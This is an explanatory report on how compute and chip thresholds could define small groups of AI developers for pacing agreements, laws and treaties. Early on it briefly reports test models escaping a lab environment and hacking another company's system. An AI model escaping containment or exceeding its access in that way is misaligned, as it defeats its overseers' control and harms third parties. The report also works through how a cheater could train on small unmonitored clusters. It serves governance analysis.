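# Compute and chip-production thresholds for defining small groups of AI developers

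## What does a threshold do when a few AI developers try to coordinate?

A compute threshold is an amount of computation, or of the chips that perform it, above which a rule applies to an AI developer, model, chip or state. A US executive order introduced the first one in AI policy in October 2023, and European lawmakers adopted another in 2024. President Trump revoked the US order in January 2025. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) traces this history and makes the legal case for thresholds. The US and European rules dealt with matters such as reporting and testing. Thresholds gained a second possible use in 2026, when people at the leading AI companies began asking for a way to slow down together. An agreement to do so would have to specify its members, and a threshold could define them.

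In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing "the frontier of automated AI development". The frontier is the highest level of AI capability that any developer has reached at a given date, and automated AI development means AI systems doing AI research. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a lab environment and hacked another company's system (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, CNN). The signatories argued that competition puts each company and each country under pressure not to slow down alone.

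Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and one of the signatories, followed in September with a plan. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps:

1. Each frontier AI company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this step on its own.
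2. Frontier AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law would otherwise get in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

By November, embedded evaluators had started work at Anthropic, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which also discusses principles for legislation.

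The first two steps use the phrase "frontier AI companies", to which Amodei attached no number. A voluntary promise hardly needs a definition, since a company joins by promising. *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* (Hindustan Times) reports that six executives signed a White House accord on AI safety in September 2026, while Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign. A definition matters much more once a government compels unwilling companies, and Amodei regards regulation of all US frontier companies as the most effective method. The July signatures suggest that the phrase can cover a wide range of companies. Everyone signed as an employee of a frontier AI company, including John Schulman of the startup Thinking Machines and, in the list of 1,324 names that Willison (2026) saw a few days later, Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence.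 A threshold would have to settle whether either firm belongs in the same group as Google.

### Why the proposals start small

The reasons for starting with few parties are mostly practical. Each additional party is one more that can refuse. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) uses this argument for starting inside the United States, because an international deal needs at least one more government to agree, and the US and Chinese governments would find it harder to settle on a set of auditors than the US government would alone. An agreement that is easy to start will not necessarily last.

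Checking compliance also takes more work as the group grows. In one of the project's schemes, each company must devote, for example, 70% of its computing to outside customers and 25% to published safety research, and every company needs a team of auditors with the access of a privileged employee to check the split. In another scheme, the government caps the risk of catastrophe that a company may incur, and the cap depends on how many companies there are. The project's illustration tolerates a total chance of AI takeover of around 40%, which works out at roughly 1% a month for each of three frontier companies, a figure the project concedes is enormously high. If ten companies shared the same total over the same period, each would get about 0.3% a month.

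None of this helps unless the few developers hold most of the capability, as they seem to at present. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) put the number of US firms producing frontier systems at five to ten, with each system costing hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The leaders can also move quickly when they want to. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that on 12 September 2026 the four biggest AI labs, within nine hours of one another, endorsed a slower pace of development.

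A small group of market leaders agreeing to slow down looks to some people like a cartel. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* warns that only deep-pocketed incumbents could carry the burdens of regulation and that newcomers would go under. A high threshold weakens this objection because it puts the burden on incumbents and spares newcomers until they grow. Some recent AI bills apply only to developers with $500 million or more in annual revenue, but according to Lawfare, startups dispute that this exemption frees them from higher compliance costs. No threshold addresses the other part of the cartel charge, that companies which agree on a pace have stopped competing on it.

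### How to count compute

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that a developer uses to produce a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one basic arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. Inference compute is the arithmetic that a finished model uses to answer or act. A single answer takes far less compute than a training run, but a popular model gives many answers, and Pistillo and colleagues note that over time inference compute can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude. Developers can also let a model work longer on each question instead of training it further.

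A FLOP count is a total, like the distance a car has travelled, while the speed of a chip is a rate, in FLOP per second. The two connect through a simple formula:

**FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds**

Peak speed is the most operations one chip can perform in a second. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak a training run achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other.

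A developer using 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the 2023 executive order, in about 116 days. This assumes that each chip has a peak speed of roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and that utilisation is 40%. Together the chips would then perform 25,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 10¹⁹ FLOP per second and reach the threshold after ten million seconds. With 100,000 of the same chips, the developer would reach it in 29 days.

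Chips differ in speed, so analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. The total measures how much computing an actor could do, while training compute measures how much it has already used to train a model.

The count is a little less objective than the formula suggests, and a developer close to a threshold could fall on either side of it depending on the counting convention. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, accepts multiplying chip-days by peak speed, at least for a first assessment. This ignores utilisation, so the run above would count as 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 10²⁶. The Forum would also exclude versions of a model that the developer later discards. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run,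 the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of general data, whereas the European Union's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

### Why compute stands in for capability

A pacing agreement is concerned with capability, especially dangerous capability, but nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Compute can be measured, so it serves as a proxy for capability.

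The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a regulator can know which training runs to watch before they start. A developer has to plan how many chips to use and for how long, so it can estimate the total compute in advance. An outsider can check the claim afterwards, because large runs usually need many specialised chips, and these often belong to a cloud company that has its own records of who rented them. Compute also tracks cost. Only a rich organisation can pay for a frontier run, so a high threshold leaves out universities, small companies and individual researchers without a specific exemption.

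Training compute is only loosely linked to capability. Researchers have found "scaling laws", under which a model's prediction errors fall fairly smoothly as training compute, data and model size increase. Useful abilities emerge less regularly. Pistillo and colleagues cite GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, whose early versions scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication before performance jumped at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers reply that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. They may well be right, but all-or-nothing outcomes are usually what matter for a rule about dangerous abilities. A compute figure is therefore decent evidence that one model is stronger than another trained by similar methods, but it doesn't reliably show what either can do.

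Some dangerous systems need very little compute. When researchers used MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to search for toxic molecules, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known biochemical agents. A compute threshold set at frontier level would not cover a tool like this.

People who defend compute thresholds generally know that a threshold can select which developers to examine but can't measure how dangerous they are. Pistillo and colleagues want a threshold to work as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", with a mechanism for updating it, because better methods keep reducing the compute that a given capability requires. The Frontier Model Forum would prefer thresholds based on capability and treats compute as a stopgap until those mature. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for mandatory testing of models above "a threshold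 of compute", without giving a figure. Whether the government could block a model would depend on the test results.

### Ten invented developers

In a small-group agreement, a threshold needs to cover the developers with the capability that matters, leave the others out, and keep the group small over time. A threshold can meet one of these requirements and fail another. To see how, suppose there are ten hypothetical developers and the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP for a developer's largest training run.

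| Developer | Largest run (FLOP) | Has the capability that matters? | Covered? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | Right |
| B | 3 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | Right |
| C | 2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | Right |
| D | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | No | Yes | Needlessly covered |
| E | 8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No | Missed |
| F | 4 × 10²⁵ | No | No | Right |
| G | 3 × 10²⁵ | No | No | Right |
| H | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No | Missed |
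| I | 1 × 10²⁵ | No | No | Right |
| J | 5 × 10²⁴ | No | No | Right |

The threshold covers four developers. One of them, D, doesn't need to be covered; perhaps it spent its compute on a model that makes videos. The threshold misses two capable developers, E and H. E might have better training methods than its rivals. H might have started from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters another developer had published for anyone to run and modify, so that developer did most of the computing.

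Moving the threshold only exchanges one error for another. A threshold of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP covers all five capable developers but also D, F and G, which makes a group of eight. A threshold of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP covers only three developers, all of them capable, but misses E and H. No compute threshold selects exactly the five capable developers, because D used more compute than E or H but is less capable.

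If the threshold is only a filter, a second stage of testing can correct needless coverage but not a miss. Evaluators examine D, find little, and release it from coverage, but they never examine E or H. This is a reason to set the filter low. However, a low filter covers more companies, and pacing needs extensive second-stage testing by evaluators inside each one. The practical case for a small group was that such evaluators are expensive and few. A miss is also worse under pacing than under a reporting rule, because A, B and C have slowed down and E has not.

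A fixed threshold also covers more developers as training compute grows. Suppose every developer's largest run becomes five times bigger, which is near the upper end of the fourfold to fivefold annual growth in training compute that Pistillo and colleagues report for notable and frontier models from 2010 to May 2024. The threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP then covers eight of the ten developers. Something similar has already happened at 10²³ FLOP, which two models exceeded in 2017 and more than 200 had exceeded by the time the article appeared. Whether the larger group is a failure depends on the aim. Preventing a fixed harm, such as help with building a biological weapon, may require covering all eight developers, in which case the group could not have stayed small, but if the aim is to slow whoever is in front, most of the eight don't need to be covered.

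### Models, developers and states

The threshold in the table measured a model, but the group it defined consisted of developers. A threshold can apply to a model, a developer or a state, and the choice changes who is in the group.

Most training-compute thresholds in law apply first to a model. This suits testing before release, because there is a specific model to test, but someone still has to decide what counts as one model. Developers make many variants from a single base, and the Frontier Model Forum recommends reporting only the best variant from each fixed period, such as six months.

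Pacing also covers unreleased models and the AI agents that do a company's research, so it fits more naturally with a threshold on the developer, such as annual revenue or total chips. A developer that trains ten models at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP each never crosses a model threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, although it has used five times that much compute in all. The AI Futures Project's minimum shares for customers and safety research apply to a developer's whole stock of computing, so the FLOP used to train its largest model would be an odd way to decide who must meet them.

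Amodei's third step is about states. A government checking whether another is keeping an agreement cannot easily see individual training runs, so it is more natural to count the chips in the other country, in H100-equivalents. The AI Futures Project worries about "dark compute", meaning chips outside the agreement that nobody monitors. By the arithmetic above, 100,000 hidden H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP every month.

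## Which developers do training-compute thresholds cover?

The European Union sets its training-compute threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and California sets one at 10²⁶. Most proposals for an international treaty would set a lower one than either. Changing the threshold by a factor of ten considerably changes which developers it covers, including whether it covers the Chinese company DeepSeek.

### The thresholds in law

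The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do a wide range of tasks, poses "systemic risk" once its cumulative training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. The threshold applies to each model, and the company that provides the model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. These duties took effect in August 2025. A provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that it considers equally risky.

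A model can exceed 10²⁵ FLOP and still fall outside the EU AI Act. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) points out that the EU would not regulate a model that its developer offers only in China, and that a model that only makes images or video may not count as general-purpose. The EU's AI Office can also raise or lower the threshold.

The US threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP comes from Executive Order 14110, which was issued in 2023 and has since been revoked. Companies that crossed it had to report their training plans, security and safety tests to the federal government, but could then continue. The order set a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, so its drafters evidently did not expect one number to suit every danger. The Biden administration reused the 10²⁶ figure in its export rules of January 2025, and *International Agreements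 on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, used it too. None of these thresholds counts inference compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU Act, the US order and Britain's emerging code of practice, and found that none of them addresses inference compute.

California tried again with SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to Center Forward (2026). The law defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates. All frontier developers must publish a report with each new frontier model and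 report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Only the large ones must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same two figures. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has passed a similar law that adds annual independent audits from 2028.

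### What a revenue test leaves out

A company can train a frontier model long before it sells anything. Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's startup, is the usual example. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would include a revenue threshold in the definition of a frontier developer itself. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the resulting gap the "Ilya loophole", because a lab with plenty of capital and no revenue could train frontier models and have no obligations under the act.

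*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would sort developers into three tiers. Training compute alone puts a developer in the base tier, and its disclosure and incident-reporting duties start the day it crosses the threshold. The upper two tiers add size tests, including one for spending on AI development. In the top tier, where the size thresholds rise to $5 billion and $10 billion, a developer must also retain a licensed outside body to assess whether it is keeping catastrophic risk acceptably low. The bill defines catastrophic risk as the risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the top tier would likely contain roughly five companies.

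That is about the right size of group for a pacing agreement, and money mostly determines which developers are in it. Anthropic's draft bill takes a similar approach. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the company's underlying framework covers only developers that build very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or budget more than $1 billion a year for AI research. Safe Superintelligence would be covered under the second test if it spent enough.

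The FRONTIER Act goes beyond disclosure by letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend a developer's work on a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill's final form is uncertain. One of its two lead authors, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it and might advance it without the other, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Her version would add audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors.

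Congress has other bills with compute thresholds, and some of them would do much more to a developer that crossed:

- S. 2938, from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would put developers into a federal evaluation programme if they start a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. Legisletter's *S. 2938* notes that publishing an open-weight model would count as deploying it.
- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar, would freeze every system at or above 10²⁵ FLOP until a new federal department had issued safety rules. Developers could not train, modify or fine-tune such a system in the meantime. These details come from Heffernan (2026), in *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment*, an opinion piece hostile to the bill.

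The same 10²⁵ FLOP threshold would require testing in the EU and a halt in the United States, so a company would have far more reason to dispute its FLOP count in the United States.

Some legislators have proposed using capability instead of a compute figure. Under Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, the Department of Commerce would designate models by capability, and their developers would have seven days to report dangerous activity, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Senator Warner's bill also defines frontier models by capability, according to King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*. Under either bill, a company would have to wait for a test or an official decision to learn whether it was covered.

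### Treaty proposals go lower

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted the most detailed treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose these thresholds:

| Training | Treatment |
|---|---|
| New run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
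| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with advance approval and monitoring |
| Run below 10²² FLOP | Unrestricted |

In the monitored band, the developer's government would hand over the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP before the run began. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list, and the treaty's technical body could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

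The separate limit on further training deals with existing models. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and many are open-weight, so recalling them under a treaty would be impossible. Under the limit, people could keep using these models but could not improve them much. The limit would have constrained developer H in the earlier example, which became capable by building on somebody else's model.

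The draft also accounts for numerical precision, because chips can do arithmetic faster with shorter, less precise numbers. Scher and colleagues count either the operations a developer performed or the equivalent number at 16-bit precision, whichever is higher. A developer therefore can't lower the count by switching to 8-bit numbers, and each 32-bit operation counts as more than one.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would need. The institute describes its threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP as a gamble that this is too little to build one with the methods available when the treaty starts. It accepts that today's frontier models, which are far above the threshold, are not yet dangerous in the relevant sense.

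Part of the margin allows for delay, since MIRI imagines the treaty taking effect one to two years after the proposal. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, and suspects that the true rate is faster. At the estimated rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP after two years would produce a model as capable as one trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start, which is more than DeepSeek used for its R1 model.

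The lower threshold has a more practical basis. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that the draft's chip rules would leave unmonitored, would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, so a hobbyist would not cross that threshold by accident. The same cluster would take two years to reach 10²⁴, which would make cheating slow. However, MIRI admits that inspectors probably could not find small clusters reliably. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than a run of 10²⁴ on 1,000.

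Earlier treaties have set limits below what the parties already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. MIRI's draft would allow exceptions, such as for self-driving cars and medical technology, and the technical body could change the thresholds. In an emergency, its director could change them immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless an executive council approved it. The council's only members would initially be the United States and China.

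The small group in this plan is that council. The compute thresholds would bind every developer in every participating country, and MIRI wants all countries to join. A threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP makes sense for regulating developers that broadly, but not for selecting a small group.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty without specifying its compute threshold. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set and revise the threshold and decide how to count compute. Models above it would undergo audits during development, and the institutes or other public bodies could examine their inner workings. If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, the state would have to make the developer pause. The treaty would ideally cover both military and civilian models, and Scholefield and colleagues consider American and Chinese membership essential.

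Leaving the number to experts makes it easier to update and keeps the treaty from including a figure that may be outdated before ratification. But a government deciding whether to sign would not know which of its companies the treaty would cover. The other proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set numerical thresholds, which range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold spread. Some have several levels. One would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models above 10²³ FLOP and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

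The treaties set lower compute thresholds than the laws do, mainly, it seems, because the treaties are meant to prevent superintelligence. A reporting law that misses one model can still cover the next, but a failure to prevent superintelligence could not be corrected later, so the treaty thresholds are set low enough to cover many models unnecessarily.

### Who is above each threshold

Few companies now publish their training compute, so outsiders usually have to estimate it. For a language model, a common approximation is:

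**Training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and its active parameters are the ones it uses for each token. Tokens are the word fragments a model learns from. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues use 3 × 10²⁴.

The table lists ten developers, each with one large model that has a reasonable public estimate of its training compute. The figures for Google and OpenAI are the ones Kumar and Manning use, and DeepSeek's comes from MIRI. The research group Epoch AI estimated the figure for xAI, and Meta published its own. The other five come from applying the formula to the sizes the developers announced.

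| Developer | Model | Training FLOP | Above 10²⁴ | Above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Gemini Ultra | 5 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes | No |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-72B | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No | No |
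| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No | No |
| Technology Innovation Institute (Abu Dhabi) | Falcon 180B | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No | No |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 | 3 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No | No |
| Databricks | DBRX | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No | No |

The group has ten members at a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, five at 10²⁵ and one at 10²⁶. These counts are minimums because all the models date from 2023 to 2025, and several of the developers have probably trained larger ones since. Anthropic and Mistral also very likely belong above 10²⁵, but only rough guesses exist for their models' training compute.

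The number of developers above a compute threshold can't exceed the number of models above it. Kumar and Manning cite Epoch AI estimates that, in April 2025, two publicly available models were above 10²⁶ FLOP and about 30 were above 10²⁵. The 30 came from far fewer than 30 developers, since companies like Google and OpenAI had several each. A fair guess for 2025 is one or two developers above 10²⁶, perhaps a dozen above 10²⁵ and a few dozen above 10²⁴.

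Cost explains most of the difference in how many developers each threshold covers. MIRI estimates that a 10²⁴ FLOP training run costs around $1 million. At the same price per operation, a 10²⁵ FLOP run would cost around $10 million and a 10²⁶ FLOP run around $100 million. Many startups and some universities can afford $1 million.

MIRI calls DeepSeek-R1 a near-frontier model, but its training used only 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the EU's threshold and one twenty-fifth of California's. MIRI's proposed ban would cover a new model of that size. But any threshold low enough to cover DeepSeek because of R1 would also cover the Technology Innovation Institute and Databricks, whose models are not now considered near-frontier.

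### One large model can bring in the whole developer

Training OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly the same as DeepSeek-R1. Neither model crosses the EU's threshold. OpenAI is still a covered developer in the EU because of its larger models, but R1 does not make DeepSeek one.

Whether a developer's smaller models are covered depends on how the rule is written. The EU's systemic-risk duties apply to individual models, so OpenAI's duties for GPT-4o do not extend to gpt-oss-120B. In California, a company becomes a frontier developer by training a single model above 10²⁶ FLOP. It must then publish a report for each frontier model, but not for its smaller models. Its duty to protect whistleblowers applies to the company rather than to individual models.

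Suppose a developer trains one model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and nine with 10²⁵ FLOP each. A rule for models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP covers only the largest of the ten. If the rule instead covers developers whose largest training run exceeds that threshold, it can apply to everything the company does.

Another reason for a pacing agreement to cover whole developers is that a company uses the same staff, chips and training methods for its large and small models. If the agreement slowed only the large models, the company could move its best researchers to the small ones. Outside evaluators with an employee's access would also have trouble doing their job if they were excluded from discussions of smaller models.

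The drawback is that one unusual training run can bring in a company that poses little danger, such as the hypothetical developer D with its video model. Coverage may also last, because California's definition applies to anyone who "has trained" a frontier model. On a plain reading, a company that crossed the threshold once remains a frontier developer even if all its later models are smaller. That would be harsh on a firm that had given up on large models, but it would usefully keep the leading developers covered if they found ways to advance with less compute.

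Scholefield and colleagues combine the two approaches. Under their treaty, each model above the threshold undergoes its own tests, and its developer undergoes separate audits of its security and management. Accredited private firms could do the audits, because they involve less sensitive information than the tests.

### How many models will cross by 2028

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would exceed each fixed threshold, using data on 296 models released from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch AI's database of notable models. Their method has four steps:

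1. Project the total compute used for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of a published forecast of 3.4 and a historical rate of 6.3, with three times as much weight on the forecast.
2. Assign 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to inference, experiments and other uses.
3. Assume that the year's largest model takes between 5% and 50% of the training compute.
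4. Divide the training compute among models of different sizes in the same pattern as in the past. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90% of it.

They ran the calculation 1,000 times with varying assumptions. The table gives the median for each year and, in brackets, the range that contained 90% of the results.

| Year | Total above 10²⁵ FLOP by year's end | Total above 10²⁶ FLOP by year's end | Released that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
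|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

By the end of 2028, California's threshold would cover more models than the EU's did at the end of 2026. The medians also imply that 48 new models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP in 2028, up from 32 in 2026.

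The ranges matter more than the medians. Kumar and Manning checked the method against 2020 to 2023 and found every observed count within the predicted range, but they had also used those years to build the method. The database omits obscure models, so the medians are a little low, especially for thresholds well below the frontier. However, the count also includes some models that the EU and US rules would not cover.

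The forecast counts models, and the number of developers should grow more slowly because each developer can release several. Only the forecast's third step bears on the number of developers. At most two developers can carry out a run as large as the largest if that run takes half of all training compute, and at most twenty can if it takes 5%. Kumar and Manning expected more companies to reach the frontier, and chose their assumptions for 2025 onwards to reflect that.

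The threshold in the last column of the table moves with the largest training run to date. A regulator could, for example, cover every model released in the next three months that used at least a tenth as much compute as the current largest run. The median then stays at 14 to 16 models a year. Raising the cutoff to about a third of the largest run lowers the median to 6 to 8.

This stability follows largely from the method's assumptions that models near the largest always receive about the same share of training compute, and that the largest model's share falls within the same range every year. If both shares hold steady, so does the number of models in the band, however much total training compute grows. Historical data provide some independent support for the stability. The database has 7 models within a factor of ten of the largest in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023, so the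 count varied but did not rise steadily.

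## Can chip production or chip ownership define the group?

AI chips are physical objects that only a few factories can make, so several proposals count chips rather than FLOP. A threshold could apply to anyone who makes more than a certain number of chips a year, or to anyone who owns more than a certain number. Either count is easier to check than training compute. But a production threshold covers manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC, which builds no frontier models, and an ownership threshold can miss OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their chips.

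### Who makes AI chips

An AI chip combines a processor specialised for the arithmetic of AI models with a large amount of fast memory. The table shows the main steps in making one. Its sources are the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, which gives market shares from 2025, and *Pax Silica*, an analysis of chip diplomacy by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank.

| Step | What happens | Who does it |
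|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers plan the chip's circuits | Mostly Nvidia; also AMD, Google, Amazon and, in China, Huawei |
| Lithography machines | A manufacturer builds the machines that print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon, using extreme ultraviolet light | ASML, of the Netherlands, alone |
| Fabrication | A factory uses those machines to produce the processor | TSMC, with around 90% of the most advanced processors |
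| High-bandwidth memory | Other factories make stacks of fast memory to go beside the processor | Two or three companies, chiefly South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung |
| Packaging and testing | A plant joins the parts into a working chip | Many plants, mainly in China, Southeast Asia and Mexico |

The last row covers chips of every kind, so it probably understates the concentration in AI chips. Nvidia's position is less secure than ASML's or TSMC's because its largest customers have started designing their own chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), one Amazon campus in Indiana held Amazon's Trainium2 chips equivalent to around 500,000 H100s at the end of 2025.

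The obvious place to count AI chips is where they are made. Most use versions of TSMC's five-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants can run, so inspectors at a few sites could count most of the world's AI chips before any customer received one. The same plants make phone chips, but AI chips are easy to tell apart by their large memory and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. Inspectors could check their count against a separate count of the memory stacks.

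Manufacturers of nuclear goods are harder to monitor than those of AI chips because there are more of them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each of the goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three.

Few of these companies could easily be replaced, so their governments could block chip production. The Elcano Royal Institute counts more than 50 points in the wider chip industry where a single region has over 65% of the world market. Some of those points are in China, which refines almost 90% of the world's rare earths. A group of every state that could disrupt chip production would therefore include China, although it is behind in making the most advanced chips.

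### The treaty draft's chip rules

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty relies on chip counts to enforce its ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the factory, through sale and transport, until a declared data centre installed it. They would monitor memory makers and packaging plants as well as processor factories. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and the treaty's executive council could cap annual global production of the chips.

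Members could buy chips from one another fairly freely, but non-members generally could not buy them, which is one of the main incentives to join. Scher and colleagues would restrict chipmaking machines more tightly, requiring even members to get the council's unanimous approval to import one. An AI chip is useful for only a few years, but a country that joined the treaty, built a chip factory and then withdrew could keep producing chips for much longer.

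Chips that customers already own would come under the treaty within 120 days. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors, and each government would update its register of such clusters at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require two weeks' notice and the approval of the treaty's technical body. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction. Large data centres could stay in place and privately owned, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move the chips to a bigger site and use them remotely.

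Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals but many organisations. A company with two standard eight-chip servers in a building would be exempt, while a company with three would have to declare them.

The 2023 US executive order also had a hardware threshold, but for much larger clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that it applied to cloud companies hosting clusters that exceeded 10²⁰ operations per second and had very fast networking. At 16-bit precision that is about 100,000 H100s, some 6,000 times the treaty's threshold. A threshold that high might identify a small group of companies, while the treaty's threshold of 16 chips is meant to find anyone who might cheat.

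### How long 16 chips would take

The draft leaves clusters of 16 H100s unmonitored because, as noted earlier, they would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. That figure comes from rearranging the formula for FLOP:

**Seconds = FLOP ÷ (chips × peak speed × utilisation)**

Scher and colleagues assume that the cheater trains with 8-bit numbers and achieves 50% utilisation. An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 8-bit precision, twice its 16-bit speed. The cluster of 16 H100s performs 16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second and reaches 10²⁴ FLOP after 63 million seconds, or 730 days.

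They call these assumptions realistic but optimistic, meaning optimistic for the cheater. Other assumptions give quite different answers:

| Precision | Utilisation | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit (newer chips) | 50% | 1 year |
| 8-bit | 50% | 2 years |
| 8-bit | 30% | 3.3 years |
| 16-bit | 50% | 4 years |
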